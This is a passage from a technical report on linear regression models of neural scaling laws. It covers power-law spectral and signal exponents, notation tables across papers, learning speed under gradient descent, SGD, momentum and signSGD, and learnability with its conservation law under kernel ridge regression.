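# Power-law eigenvalues, learnability and learning speed in linear regression models of neural scaling

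## The regression model and its two power-law assumptions

A neural scaling law is an empirical regularity in which a neural network's test loss, meaning its average error on data outside its training set, falls as a power of the number of training samples n, the number of parameters p or the amount of computation used in training. A common formula for the dependence on n and p is loss ≈ E + c₁/p^(a₁) + c₂/n^(a₂), where E is the error that remains at any scale and the other constants are fitted to measured losses. *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites two such fits for language models. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated a₁ ≈ 0.34 and a₂ ≈ 0.28, and Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) re-estimated them at 0.35 and 0.37. Developers use the exponents to decide how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

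Fits like these don't explain why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponents. As of 2024, deep networks still lacked a predictive theory, according to *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024). Many theorists therefore study linear regression, where the loss follows power laws under suitable conditions and they can calculate the average error exactly in the limit of many features and samples. Another reason to study linear regression, given in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024), is that a neural network with very wide layers can behave like a linear model during training, so results about linear regression apply to it directly.

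### Features, target and loss

Each data point consists of a vector of numerical features x and a label y to predict. The features can be raw inputs, such as pixel values, or any fixed nonlinear functions of them, and there can be infinitely many. The model's prediction is the weighted sum ŷ = ŵ · x, and training adjusts only the weights ŵ. The model is linear in these weights, but its prediction can still be a nonlinear function of the raw input when the features are nonlinear.

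Suppose the features have mean zero. Their covariance matrix C = E[x xᵀ] describes how each pair of features varies together. Its eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular directions in feature space, and the components x_i = u_i · x along them are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue λ_i is the variance of x_i, and we number the eigenvalues from largest to smallest.

In these coordinates the label is

y = Σ_i w_i x_i + ε,

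where w_i is the target's weight on direction i and ε is label noise with mean zero and variance σ². A real target may also contain a part that no weighted sum of the features can reproduce. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*, show that any target of finite variance splits into an expressible part and a remainder uncorrelated with the features. The remainder adds a constant to the loss that training cannot touch.

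The loss is the average squared error on fresh data. Because the components are uncorrelated, all cross terms vanish from the average, and the loss separates into one term per direction:

E[(ŷ − y)²] = σ² + Σ_i λ_i (ŵ_i − w_i)².

A model with all weights at zero has loss σ² + Σ_i λ_i w_i². The term s_i = λ_i w_i² is the signal power of direction i. It is the part of the target's variance along that direction, and also the loss that remains there if the model never learns it.

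Many papers rescale each component to unit variance by writing x_i = √λ_i φ_i. The coefficient of φ_i is then v_i = √λ_i w_i, and the signal power is v_i². The same target can look very different under the two conventions. For example, a direction with variance 0.01 and signal power 0.01 has a raw weight of 1 but a rescaled coefficient of 0.1.

The raw weight matters because ridge regression, the usual training method, penalizes its size. Ridge regression picks the ŵ that minimizes the average squared error on the n training samples plus a penalty proportional to the squared length of ŵ. Capturing signal power s_i in full adds w_i² = s_i/λ_i to that squared length, so the same amount of signal incurs a larger penalty where the variance is lower. Gradient descent, the other common method, starts from zero weights and improves them in small steps.

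To derive predictions from this set-up, theorists usually assume that the average error would stay the same if Gaussian variables with the same covariance replaced the real features. Atanasov and colleagues call this assumption Gaussian universality. The predictions then depend on the data only through the two lists λ_i and s_i and the noise level σ². In *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption by training on 256 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, with varying numbers of random nonlinear features. Although real features are far from Gaussian, the training and test errors closely matched the Gaussian predictions. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, later proved the error formula that Simon and colleagues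 had conjectured, with explicit bounds on how far it can be off. Their proof needs a condition on the features that, they say, many nonlinear settings fail, so the evidence for real data is still mostly experimental.

### Kernels, random features and wide networks

Kernel regression fits a function directly, without explicit features, using a kernel K(z, z′) that measures the similarity of two raw inputs z and z′. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) shows how to rewrite it as ridge regression on features. The first step is to solve the eigenvalue equation E_z′[K(z, z′) φ_i(z′)] = λ_i φ_i(z) for the unit-variance eigenfunctions φ_i and their eigenvalues λ_i. Setting x_i = √λ_i φ_i(z) then makes the kernel a dot product, K(z, z′) = Σ_i x_i(z) x_i(z′), and the kernel problem becomes ordinary ridge regression on the features x. Gaussian process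 regression, a Bayesian method built on the same kernels, gives the same predictions, with the assumed noise variance acting as the ridge penalty.

A random feature model of finite size p draws p random weight vectors, uses each to compute the same fixed nonlinear function of the input, and fits a linear model to the p results. Simon and colleagues describe it equivalently as a network with one hidden layer in which only the last layer is trained, and as kernel regression with a random kernel, K̂(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ_j g(r_j, z) g(r_j, z′), where r_j is the j-th random vector and g is the nonlinear function. As p grows, K̂ converges to a fixed kernel. When p is small, K̂ is a noisy, low-rank version of that kernel, which is why p can represent model size.

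Two of the main analyses simplify further by using random *linear* combinations. Lin and colleagues multiply a possibly infinite feature vector by a random Gaussian matrix with p rows. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) do the same in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* and explain why this simplification loses little. A real network expands a small input into many nonlinear features, which is hard to analyze. Maloney and colleagues instead project down from a very large hidden space that is assumed to contain all those features already. In their simulations, the eigenvalues of the projected features behaved like those of random nonlinear features computed from CIFAR-10.

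Very wide networks enter through a first-order Taylor expansion. Near its initial parameters θ₀, a network's output on input z is roughly

f(z, θ) ≈ f(z, θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(z, θ₀).

This expression is linear in the change θ − θ₀, and the features are the gradients of the output with respect to each parameter. The dot product of the features at two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Atanasov and colleagues explain that, under a suitable scaling of the parameters, training converges to kernel regression with the NTK as the width goes to infinity. Rescaling the output can also keep a narrower network in this "lazy" regime. Maloney and colleagues point out that the NTK has one feature per parameter, so p can be compared directly with a network's parameter count. In the one-hidden-layer random feature model, by contrast, the parameters far outnumber the features. All of this holds only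 while the gradients stay close to their initial values, which they do not in most networks used in practice.

### The two power laws

Nothing in the model so far produces a scaling law. If all directions have the same variance, Bordelon and Pehlevan find, the loss falls exponentially, over a number of training steps proportional to the number of features. Power-law loss curves need unequal directions. The standard assumptions are

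λ_i ∝ i^(-α) and s_i ∝ i^(-β),

with α the spectral exponent and β the signal exponent. Simon and colleagues state both laws with these letters and require them only from some index onward. The leading directions can depart from the pattern freely, because the exponents describe the tail.

The first law depends only on the inputs and features, while the second also depends on the labels. Relabeling a set of images for a different task can therefore change β but not α. Switching to another kernel can change both exponents because it alters the directions.

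With a large α, a few directions hold nearly all the variance. At α = 3 the hundredth direction has a millionth of the variance of the first, whereas at α = 1.1 it has about 0.6 percent. Cui and colleagues loosely interpret a large α as meaning that the data are effectively low-dimensional and therefore easy to fit. Jin, Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression with power-law priors and targets*, associate fast decay of a kernel's eigenvalues with smooth functions and slow decay with rough ones. A large β means that the leading directions carry almost the whole target. If β is close to 1, the target has a very long tail, so a model has to learn very many directions before the loss gets small.

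The total variances of the features and the target are finite only if both exponents exceed 1. Approximating the sum by an integral shows that the feature variance beyond direction k is about k^(-(α-1))/(α−1) when α > 1 and infinite otherwise. The total feature variance is the average squared length of the feature vector, which for a kernel is the average of K(z, z), so α ≤ 1 would mean an infinite average similarity of an input to itself. The same calculation for the target gives a remaining signal of about k^(-(β-1))/(β−1) beyond direction k when β > 1. Ignoring label noise, this remaining signal is the loss of a model that has learned the first k directions perfectly and nothing else, which is why β − 1 appears repeatedly in scaling exponents.

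With a finite list of features, every sum is finite, so the conditions instead ensure that the sums converge as the list grows and that the results do not depend on where it stops. For this reason, Maloney and colleagues make their hidden space much larger than both n and p. If either exceeds the number of directions in that space, the power-law spectrum has ended and the scaling law no longer holds.

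### The older form: capacity and source

Statisticians had worked with nearly the same assumptions for years before neural scaling laws became a subject. Defilippis and colleagues credit Caponnetto and De Vito, in 2007, with the optimal error rate for ridge regression under two conditions. The capacity condition bounds the eigenvalues and the source condition bounds the target:

Σ_i λ_i^(1/α) < ∞ and Σ_i λ_i^(-2r) s_i < ∞.

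The number r is the source exponent. Inserting the power laws shows how it relates to β. The terms of the second sum become i^(2αr − β), and the sum is finite when β > 1 + 2αr. The power-law target therefore sits exactly at the edge of the condition when

β = 1 + 2αr, or equivalently r = (β − 1)/(2α).

The first sum is also at the boundary between convergence and divergence, since its terms become 1/i. Cui and colleagues assume exact power laws with these limiting values. The original conditions are inequalities, which allow irregular spectra and suit upper bounds on the error. Exact power laws are less general, but they determine how fast the error actually falls.

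The source exponent r measures how quickly the remaining signal shrinks as a model learns directions with smaller eigenvalues. The signal beyond direction k scales as k^(-(β-1)), or equivalently as λ_k^(2r). How much a larger α eases learning depends on whether r or β is held fixed. Cui and colleagues fix r, so raising α also raises β and moves signal toward the leading directions. If β is fixed instead, raising α lowers r, because the signal stays in the same directions while the variance along them shrinks.

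Every kernel has an associated function space, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, in which the squared norm of a function is Σ_i w_i² = Σ_i s_i/λ_i. Under the power laws, the terms of this sum scale as i^(α − β), so the norm is finite only for β > 1 + α. At the boundary β = 1 + α, which corresponds to r = 1/2, the sum diverges logarithmically.

A target with β below 1 + α remains learnable. Its variance is finite and a linear model can approximate it as closely as one likes, but the norm of the weights grows without limit as the approximation improves. Older error bounds that depend on this norm therefore give no guarantee. Bordelon and colleagues divide their theory mainly at this boundary. They call targets inside the space easy and those outside it hard, and they regard hard targets as more typical of real datasets.

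### When every direction has the same weight

In the simplest version of the model, the target weights w_i have equal variance in every direction. Then s_i = λ_i w_i² is proportional to λ_i on average, so β = α and a single exponent determines both power laws. Maloney and colleagues draw their target weights this way because they want every label to depend on all the hidden directions. The problem then becomes harder as the space grows, which they consider necessary for imitating language model training. Lin and colleagues use the same assumption for their main theorem.

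In Bayesian terms, setting β = α assumes that the target is a typical draw from the model's prior, a Gaussian process with kernel K, because functions drawn from this process have average signal power λ_i along direction i. Jin and colleagues treat this as the special case of a correctly specified model. Simon and colleagues similarly describe β ≥ α as a task "no harder than the model anticipated".

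Defilippis and colleagues calculate the corresponding source exponent, r = ½(1 − 1/α). It is below 1/2 for every α, so the target is always outside the kernel's function space. This happens because infinitely many weights of equal variance cannot have a finite sum of squares.

If β is tied to α, we can't tell from the model whether a scaling exponent comes from the features or from the target. In Lin and colleagues' main theorem, which ties them, the part of the loss due to limited model size falls as p^(-(α-1)). Their second theorem lets β vary separately, for 1 < β < 1 + α, and the exponent becomes β − 1, so it comes from the target and not from the spectrum.

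Lin and colleagues use "hard" and "easy" in a second sense, with β = α as the reference point. They call a task relatively easy when β > α, so a task with β between α and 1 + α is easy in their terms but hard in those of Bordelon and colleagues.

### Translating the notation

The papers share a model but few symbols. The table gives each exponent in the notation of the work concerned.

| Work | α | β | r | Samples n | Model size p |
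|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and Pehlevan | b | a | (a − 1)/(2b) | tm (steps × batch size) | N |
| Cui and colleagues | α | 1 + 2αr | r | n | infinite |
| Maloney and colleagues | 1 + α̃ | 1 + α̃ | α̃/(2 + 2α̃) | T | N |
| Simon and colleagues | α | β | (β − 1)/(2α) | n | k |
| Lin and colleagues | a | b | (b − 1)/(2a) | N | M |
| Defilippis and colleagues | α | 1 + 2αr | r | n | p |
| Bordelon and colleagues | α | 1 + αβ′ | β′/2 | tB (steps × batch size) | N |
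| Jin and colleagues | α | 2β″ | (2β″ − 1)/(2α) | n | infinite |

This report adds the tilde and the primes to prevent confusion, since the papers print a plain α or β in those places. The letter β is the most confusing. Bordelon and colleagues write the signal left beyond direction k as k^(-αβ′), so their β′ equals (β − 1)/α, or 2r. Jin and colleagues use β″ as the exponent for the coefficients v_i, whose squares are the signal powers, so β″ is half of β and their condition for a finite total is β″ > 1/2. Maloney and colleagues use β for the exponent in the density of eigenvalues, which equals 1 + 1/α.

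Other letters also change meaning between papers. Lin and colleagues use N for the number of samples, while Maloney and colleagues use it for the number of features. Cui and colleagues and Defilippis and colleagues use λ for the ridge penalty and write the eigenvalues as η_k and ξ_k², respectively. Bordelon and Pehlevan use v_k for the raw weight w_i, while Simon and colleagues use v for the rescaled coefficient.

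### A running example

The example uses α = 1.5 and β = 2, with λ_i = i^(-1.5), s_i = i^(-2) and no label noise unless stated. These values are for convenience and do not describe any particular dataset, though Simon and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both use α = 1.5 in simulations. The source exponent is r = (2 − 1)/(2 × 1.5) = 1/3.

The tenth direction has about 3 percent of the first direction's variance and 1 percent of its signal power. For the hundredth, these figures are 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent. Signal falls off faster than variance, so the target is more concentrated in the first few directions than the features are. The first ten directions hold about 94 percent of the total signal but only 76 percent of the total variance, and the first hundred hold 99.4 percent of the signal.

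Since β = 2 lies between α = 1.5 and 1 + α = 2.5, this task counts as easy by one definition and hard by the other. The raw weights satisfy w_i² = i^(-0.5), which falls too slowly for the sum of the squared weights to be finite. Fitting the first hundred directions exactly takes weights with a squared length of about 19, and fitting the first ten thousand takes about 199, although the extra 9,900 directions contain only 0.6 percent of the signal.

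## How feature variance sets the speed at which each direction is learned

The simplest case is gradient descent on the population loss, meaning the average over all possible data, as if the training set were unlimited. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight ŵ_i is 2λ_i(ŵ_i − w_i). Absorbing the 2 into the learning rate η, which scales the size of each step, gives the update

ŵ_i ← ŵ_i − ηλ_i(ŵ_i − w_i).

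No other direction appears in this update, so the model learns each direction separately. Every step multiplies the weight error along direction i by 1 − ηλ_i. Starting from zero weights, the loss after t steps is therefore

L(t) = σ² + Σ_i s_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2t).

Training converges if η is below 2/λ₁. When ηλ_i is small, the factor (1 − ηλ_i)^(2t) is close to exp(−2ηλ_i t), so the squared error shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(2ηλ_i) steps. Learning direction i therefore takes time proportional to 1/λ_i, which grows as i^α under the first power law.

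Learning is slow along a low-variance direction because a weight error there barely changes the predictions, so it contributes little to the gradient. The size of the target weight w_i does not affect the speed, because a larger w_i makes the initial error larger but leaves the fraction of it removed at each step the same.

In the running example, λ₁ = 1, and with a learning rate of 0.5, direction i takes about i^1.5 steps to learn. Direction 100 therefore takes about 1,000 steps, compared with about one for direction 1.

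### The moving boundary and the time law

After t steps, the model has mostly learned the directions with 2ηλ_i t above 1 and mostly not learned the others. With λ₁ = 1, the boundary lies near direction (2ηt)^(1/α), and the transition across it is gradual. In the running example, the boundary reaches direction 100 after 1,000 steps. The share of signal power still unlearned is then 6 percent at direction 50, 37 percent at direction 100 and 70 percent at direction 200.

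The loss still to be removed is roughly the signal beyond the boundary. Putting k = (2ηt)^(1/α) into the tail formula k^(-(β-1))/(β−1) gives a loss that falls as t^(-(β-1)/α). Replacing the sum over directions by an integral also gives the constant:

L(t) − σ² ≈ (1/α) Γ((β−1)/α) (2ηt)^(-(β-1)/α),

where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial to non-integers. For the running example this is about 0.90 t^(-2/3). After 1,000 steps the loss is 0.009, or about half a percent of its starting value, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 32 times as many steps.

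Bordelon and Pehlevan reach the same exponent by finding the direction that contributes most to the remaining loss at time t. Its index is (2αηt/β)^(1/α), which is about 83 after 1,000 steps in the example. This index grows in proportion to t^(1/α), as does the index of the boundary.

The spectral exponent α alone determines when the model learns each direction, and β determines how much learning that direction reduces the loss. If new labels raise β from 2 to 3 in the running example, the boundary moves as before but the loss falls as t^(-4/3). If instead α rises to 3 and β stays at 2, the boundary reaches only direction 10 after 1,000 steps and the loss falls as t^(-1/3).

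The time exponent ζ = (β−1)/α is twice the source exponent r. With r fixed, changing α does not affect ζ, because β changes to compensate. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2022) prove a general version of this in *Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions*. For gradient descent, a limit on how much signal lies below each eigenvalue is enough to guarantee the rate, and adding a condition on how fast the eigenvalues decay cannot improve it.

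Their result also explains why the textbook guarantee is a poor guide. Under that guarantee, the loss falls at least as fast as 1/t, with a constant proportional to the squared length of the target's weights. For targets outside the kernel's function space (β ≤ 1 + α), this constant is infinite, so the guarantee gives no bound. Velikanov and Yarotsky trained a network in the lazy regime on MNIST images of handwritten digits, and its loss fell only as about t^(-0.25) until very late in training. The measured spectra had α ≈ 1.37 and β ≈ 1.34, which predict that exponent. At this rate, a tenfold reduction in loss takes 10,000 times as many steps.

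Bordelon and Pehlevan made a similar comparison for networks with 500 units per layer, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They fitted α and β to the neural tangent kernels, and the predicted exponents closely matched the measured loss curves. Deeper fully connected networks trained faster on MNIST because their eigenvalue spectra were flatter, while their distribution of signal was nearly the same. A convolutional network outperformed a fully connected one on CIFAR-10 because its signal tail decayed faster. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, give a way to calculate the exponent without measuring a spectrum, using the dimension of the data, the smoothness of the network's activation function and the type of target.

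### Equal variances and finite lists

If every eigenvalue equals 1, each step multiplies the signal part of the loss by (1 − η)², whatever the target. This is the exponential decay mentioned earlier. It has no slow tail because all directions are learned at the same speed.

The loss also eventually decays exponentially when the number of directions is finite. Once t exceeds about 1/(2ηλ_min), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, only the slowest direction still contributes noticeably to the loss. With 10,000 directions in the running example, this happens after about a million steps. De Sa, Ahle and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra*, argue that for many real datasets λ_min is so small that training never gets that far, so a power law describes the loss better.

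Learning speed depends on the eigenvalues of the training data, which can differ from those of the population. De Sa and colleagues consider features with equal population variances and a fixed dataset with as many samples as features. By chance, some combinations of features vary very little within such a dataset, so its eigenvalues extend down to zero. The squared weight error then falls as a power law with exponent 1/2, whereas it would fall exponentially if training used the population loss. They also show that the order of the samples affects only the constant factor in this case. Shuffling the dataset once gives an error smaller by a factor of √2 than drawing samples independently, without extra computation.

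### The noise of stochastic gradient descent

In practice, training estimates each gradient from a small batch of m samples. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Bordelon and Pehlevan solve it exactly for Gaussian features and a fresh batch at every step. Let c_i(t) be the squared weight error along direction i, averaged over the random batches. Without label noise,

c(t+1) = A c(t), with A = (I − ηΛ)² + (η²/m)(Λ² + λλᵀ),

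where λ is the vector of eigenvalues and Λ the diagonal matrix containing them. The average loss is L(t) = λᵀAᵗc(0), with c_i(0) = w_i².

The first part of A is ordinary gradient descent. The rest comes from the randomness of the batch and disappears as m grows. The last term, λλᵀ, is the only one that links different directions. At each step it adds (η²/m)λ_i L(t) to the squared error along direction i. The directions are linked because the prediction error on each sample combines the weight errors from all directions, and the update along direction i multiplies this combined error by x_i. Even a direction already learned therefore receives random updates while errors remain elsewhere. These updates shrink as the loss falls, so SGD can still reach zero loss at a constant learning rate.

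For N directions of equal variance and m samples per step, the best learning rate is m/(m+N+1), and each step multiplies the average loss by 1 − m/(m+N+1). The loss still decays exponentially, but the number of steps needed for a given reduction is proportional to N/m. With 1,000 directions and one sample per step, a tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 steps.

**Stability.** Too large a learning rate or too small a batch makes the random pushes grow faster than training can remove them. For λ₁ = 1 and η up to 1, Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the loss diverges whenever

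m < η|λ|²/(2 − η), where |λ|² = Σ_i λ_i².

Passing this test does not guarantee convergence. Velikanov, Kuznedelev and Yarotsky (2022), in *A view of mini-batch SGD via generating functions*, derive a sharper condition, which for Gaussian features and plain SGD becomes

U = Σ_i ηλ_i / (2m − η(m+1)λ_i) < 1.

U is the total future loss that one unit of present loss creates through gradient noise. In the running example with η = 1, the first test rules out a batch size of one. The sharper condition also rules out two, but a batch of three is stable. At η = 0.5, a batch of one is barely stable, with U ≈ 0.93, while a batch of ten gives U ≈ 0.08.

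With label noise, SGD at a constant learning rate levels off above the lowest possible loss, σ². Bordelon and Pehlevan's formula for the final loss simplifies to σ² + σ²U/(1 − U). At η = 0.5, the excess over σ² is about 8 percent of σ² with ten samples per batch and about 14 times σ² with one sample. The time law can hold only until the loss nears this final value.

For a given number of steps, a larger batch never raises the average loss. But when the total number of samples, tm, is fixed, larger batches mean fewer steps. Bordelon and Pehlevan estimate the best batch size for this case by minimizing a lower bound on the loss. If η is fixed and small, the estimate is twice the smallest batch size that passes their stability test. This is proportional to |λ|², so steeper spectra favor smaller batches. If η can also be adjusted, the estimate is a batch of one sample with η = 1/(1 + |λ|²), or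 about 0.45 in the running example. This heuristic accounts for the number of samples but not the running time. Parallel hardware can process a large batch in little more time than a small one, which favors larger batches than the estimate suggests.

Real features are not Gaussian, so the exact loss depends on their fourth moments (averages of products of four components) as well as on the eigenvalues. Bordelon and Pehlevan prove that if these moments are larger than the Gaussian ones by at most a certain factor, the loss is no higher than the Gaussian formula gives for a batch smaller by that factor. For random nonlinear features of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the fourth moments they examined were within about 5 percent of the Gaussian values, and the theory predicted the loss curves well.

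When training reuses a fixed set of samples, the training loss can still go to zero, but the test loss levels off at a value that depends on the number of samples. This happens because the updates stay within the directions those samples span.

### When the time law survives the noise

The coupling term adds squared weight error in proportion to λ_i, and the loss weights that error by λ_i again. Gradient noise therefore adds loss along direction i in proportion to λ_i², or i^(-2α). This added loss behaves like the loss from an additional target with signal exponent 2α, and training reduces it at the usual speed for each direction. Replacing β with 2α in the time law shows that this part of the loss falls as t^(-(2 − 1/α)).

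At late times the slower of the two decays determines the loss. The law t^(-(β-1)/α) therefore survives if

α > 1 and β < 2α,

provided the learning rate is stable and there is no label noise. Velikanov and colleagues call this the signal-dominated phase. Noise there changes only the constant, which it multiplies by 1/(1 − U). The running example satisfies the condition, since 2 is less than 3. At η = 0.5 its loss still falls as t^(-2/3), but it is about 15 times the noiseless value with one sample per batch and 8 percent above it with ten.

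When β exceeds 2α, the target is so concentrated in the leading directions that removing the noise takes longer than learning the target. With α = 1.5 and β = 4, for example, the exponent drops from 2 to 4/3. If the learning rate is small or the batch is large, the loss follows the noiseless law at first and may do so throughout a realistic training run.

For α ≤ 1, the variances have an infinite sum, so U is infinite and the loss eventually diverges at any constant learning rate. For α ≤ 1/2, the loss diverges at the first step. A model with finitely many features avoids this divergence, but its learning rate has to shrink as features are added.

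Velikanov and colleagues place both MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the signal-dominated phase. Networks trained on MNIST with batch sizes of 10 and 100 closely matched the predicted exponent of about 0.25. Both are small image tasks, so these results do not show which phase applies to language models.

### Momentum and acceleration

Heavy Ball, the basic form of momentum, adds a fraction μ of the previous step to each new one. If the learning rate η and μ stay constant, the effect at late times is the same as raising the learning rate to η/(1 − μ). With μ = 0.9, the slow directions all learn ten times faster, but the ratios between their speeds stay the same, and so does the exponent.

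Changing μ during training can have a larger effect. The table lists the exponents that Velikanov and Yarotsky prove for training without gradient noise. None of them can be improved under the stated power-law conditions.

| Method | Exponent of the loss | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent or Heavy Ball, constant settings | ζ | 0.67 |
| Steepest descent (best learning rate at every step) | ζ | 0.67 |
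| Gradient descent or Heavy Ball, planned schedule | 2ζ | 1.33 |
| Conjugate gradients (best η and μ at every step) | (2 + α)ζ | 2.33 |

The Heavy Ball schedule moves μ gradually toward 1. The boundary then advances as t^(2/α) instead of t^(1/α), so the learning time of direction i grows only as i^(α/2). In the running example, direction 100 takes about 32 times as long as direction 1, instead of 1,000 times. Conjugate gradients do better by using the gaps between eigenvalues, but rounding errors build up quickly and limit the method in practice. No method in the table is fast when ζ is small. On the MNIST problem above, even conjugate gradients would have an exponent of only about 0.8.

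The Heavy Ball schedule fails for SGD. Stability puts a ceiling on η/(1 − μ), and moving μ toward 1 eventually breaks through it. Yarotsky (2025), in *Corner Gradient Descent*, notes that every method with constant settings and a finite memory of past gradients has the same exponent as plain SGD in the signal-dominated phase. He then constructs methods with infinite memory that can multiply the exponent by any factor up to

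min(2, α, 2α/β).

In the running example, the limit is 1.5, which would change the rate from t^(-2/3) to 1/t. A practical version that stores five extra vectors came close to the predicted speed-up on synthetic data and MNIST.

*Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) obtains a smaller gain with a simpler method, using momentum whose strength depends on model size or declines over time. The method improves on SGD when α > 1. The best declining schedule multiplies the time exponent by 2 − 1/α, raising it to about 0.89 in the running example. The method also had a better loss exponent than SGD on language models built from LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, while ordinary momentum did not.

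### Using only the sign of the gradient

Developers train most large language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Theorists often replace it with signSGD, which moves every weight by the same distance γ, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (Kim, Song and Yun, 2026) analyzes signSGD for a linear model whose p inputs are random linear combinations of power-law features, using one fresh sample per step.

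In this model, directions with larger eigenvalues are still learned faster under signSGD. Each of the p features is a random combination containing a bit of every direction, so the features have similar variances and signSGD rescales them all about equally. SGD's steps shrink as the errors shrink, but signSGD's do not, so every direction's learning speed grows as 1/√L(t).

A short calculation gives the new exponent. If T is the equivalent training time under gradient descent, then L ∝ T^(-ζ), and T grows at a rate proportional to L^(-1/2), or T^(ζ/2). Solving for T gives

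L(t) ∝ t^(-2ζ/(2−ζ)) for ζ < 2,

which is always faster than t^(-ζ). In the running example the loss falls as 1/t and the boundary advances in proportion to t.

The drawback is that the noise no longer fades as the loss falls. For α > 1 and a constant step size γ, the noise floor is proportional to γ²p, so larger models need smaller steps. In the running example, this cancels the gain. The lowest loss a model of size p can reach is proportional to 1/p, and bringing the noise floor that low requires γ ∝ 1/p. SignSGD then takes about p^1.5 steps to reach that loss, the same as SGD.

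Kim and colleagues compare signSGD with SGD when the computing budget is divided optimally between model size and training steps. For α > 1 and constant learning rates, the loss falls faster with signSGD when β > 2α, which is exactly where gradient noise dominates in SGD. For β between 2α and 2α + 1, the loss scales as the budget to the power −(β−1)/β with signSGD and −(2α−1)/(2α) with SGD. At α = 1.5 and β = 3.5, these exponents are −0.71 and −0.67. For α between 1/2 and 1, signSGD is also better over most of the noise-limited range, except in a region where α is below 2/3 and β is large.

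SignSGD has a second advantage over SGD for targets with very long tails if the learning rate rises, stays constant and then decays, as it often does in language model training. The final decay removes noise while slowing progress only a little. This decay helps signSGD when α > 1 and β < α + (α−1)/(2α−1), a range in which Kim and colleagues find no such benefit for SGD. The improvement can be small. At α = 1.5 and β = 1.6, the guaranteed exponent rises from 0.240 to 0.247.

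Kim and colleagues conjecture that Adam follows the same laws as signSGD when it averages squared gradients over a long enough period. They support this with a heuristic argument and simulations in the same linear model. Ferbach and colleagues also simulated Adam on power-law features and found about the same scaling as for SGD. The two results are compatible because signSGD and SGD have equal compute exponents over much of the range of α and β.

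## How much of each direction a given number of samples captures

Given enough time, gradient descent on the population loss learns every direction. A training set of n samples can determine at most n linear combinations of the weights, and along most directions the fitted model recovers only part of the target's coefficient.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, call this part the learnability of a direction. Suppose the target has rescaled coefficient v_i on direction i and kernel ridge regression returns the estimate v̂_i. Averaged over training sets of size n,

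E[v̂_i] = L_i v_i, with L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ).

The effective regularization κ is the same for every direction. The fit captures half the coefficient where λ_i = κ, 90 percent where λ_i is nine times κ and 10 percent where it is a ninth of κ. The value of κ is the positive solution of

n = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ.

Here δ is the ridge penalty, scaled for the sum of squared errors instead of their average. The right-hand side falls steadily as κ grows, so the equation has exactly one solution, which is easy to find numerically. More samples lower κ, and a larger penalty raises it.

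The form of L_i comes from isolating one direction at a time. Let φ_i be the vector of the i-th unit-variance component at the n training points. Let K_(i) be the matrix of kernel values between those points, with δ added to its diagonal and direction i's contribution taken out. For a target that lies wholly along direction i, a standard matrix identity gives the fraction captured from one particular training set:

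λ_i/(λ_i + κ_i), with 1/κ_i = φ_iᵀ K_(i)⁻¹ φ_i.

This is exact, but κ_i varies with the direction and the sample. The approximation replaces every κ_i with one constant. Simon, Dickens and colleagues argue that when many directions contribute, adding or removing one direction hardly changes κ_i, so all the κ_i must be nearly equal.

The learned coefficient v̂_i varies around its average from one training set to another, with variance equal to L_i² times the test loss, divided by n. This variance does not depend on v_i, so the fit also produces spurious coefficients on directions that carry no signal.

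### The conservation law

Without a ridge penalty, the equation for κ reduces to Σ_i L_i = n, so the learnabilities of all directions sum to the number of samples, and each is at most one. Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that this total is exact for every training set whose kernel matrix is invertible, with no Gaussian assumption. It is exact because a ridgeless fit is a projection. The fitted function is a combination of the n functions K(·, z_j), one per training input z_j, and fitting such a combination returns it unchanged. The captured fractions are the diagonal entries of this projection, and the diagonal of a projection onto an n-dimensional space sums to n. A positive ridge penalty lowers the total by δ/κ on average.

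Changing the kernel can therefore only redistribute learnability. Raising one eigenvalue raises the learnability of that direction and never raises that of any other. The law also limits how much of some targets a kernel can learn. Consider inputs made of d bits, with d odd, and a target equal to +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of ones is odd or even. For kernels that treat all rotations of the input alike, at least 2^(d−1) directions are as learnable as this target or more so, so its learnability is at most n/2^(d−1). With 21 bits, 1,000 samples capture no more than 0.1 percent of it.

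To test the law, Simon, Dickens and colleagues placed ten points on a circle, which gives exactly ten directions. They trained on n of the points with each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target, then added up the ten captured fractions. Regression with the neural tangent kernel gave a total of exactly n. Trained networks came close to n in all four designs. These were fully connected networks with one or four hidden layers and either of two activation functions (Simon, 2021, *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization*).

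In larger tests on synthetic data and on two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the formula's predicted learnabilities for individual directions also closely matched the results of both kernel regression and networks with 500 units per layer. On the synthetic data, results for 8 and 64 samples fell on a single S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of λ_i/κ. In one of these tasks, the predictions were still informative for networks with only 50 units per layer. However, the networks were small, and higher learning rates tended to make the match worse.

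Simon and colleagues find that the total learnability of a random feature model is at most the smaller of the number of samples n and the number of random features p.

### The boundary under a power law

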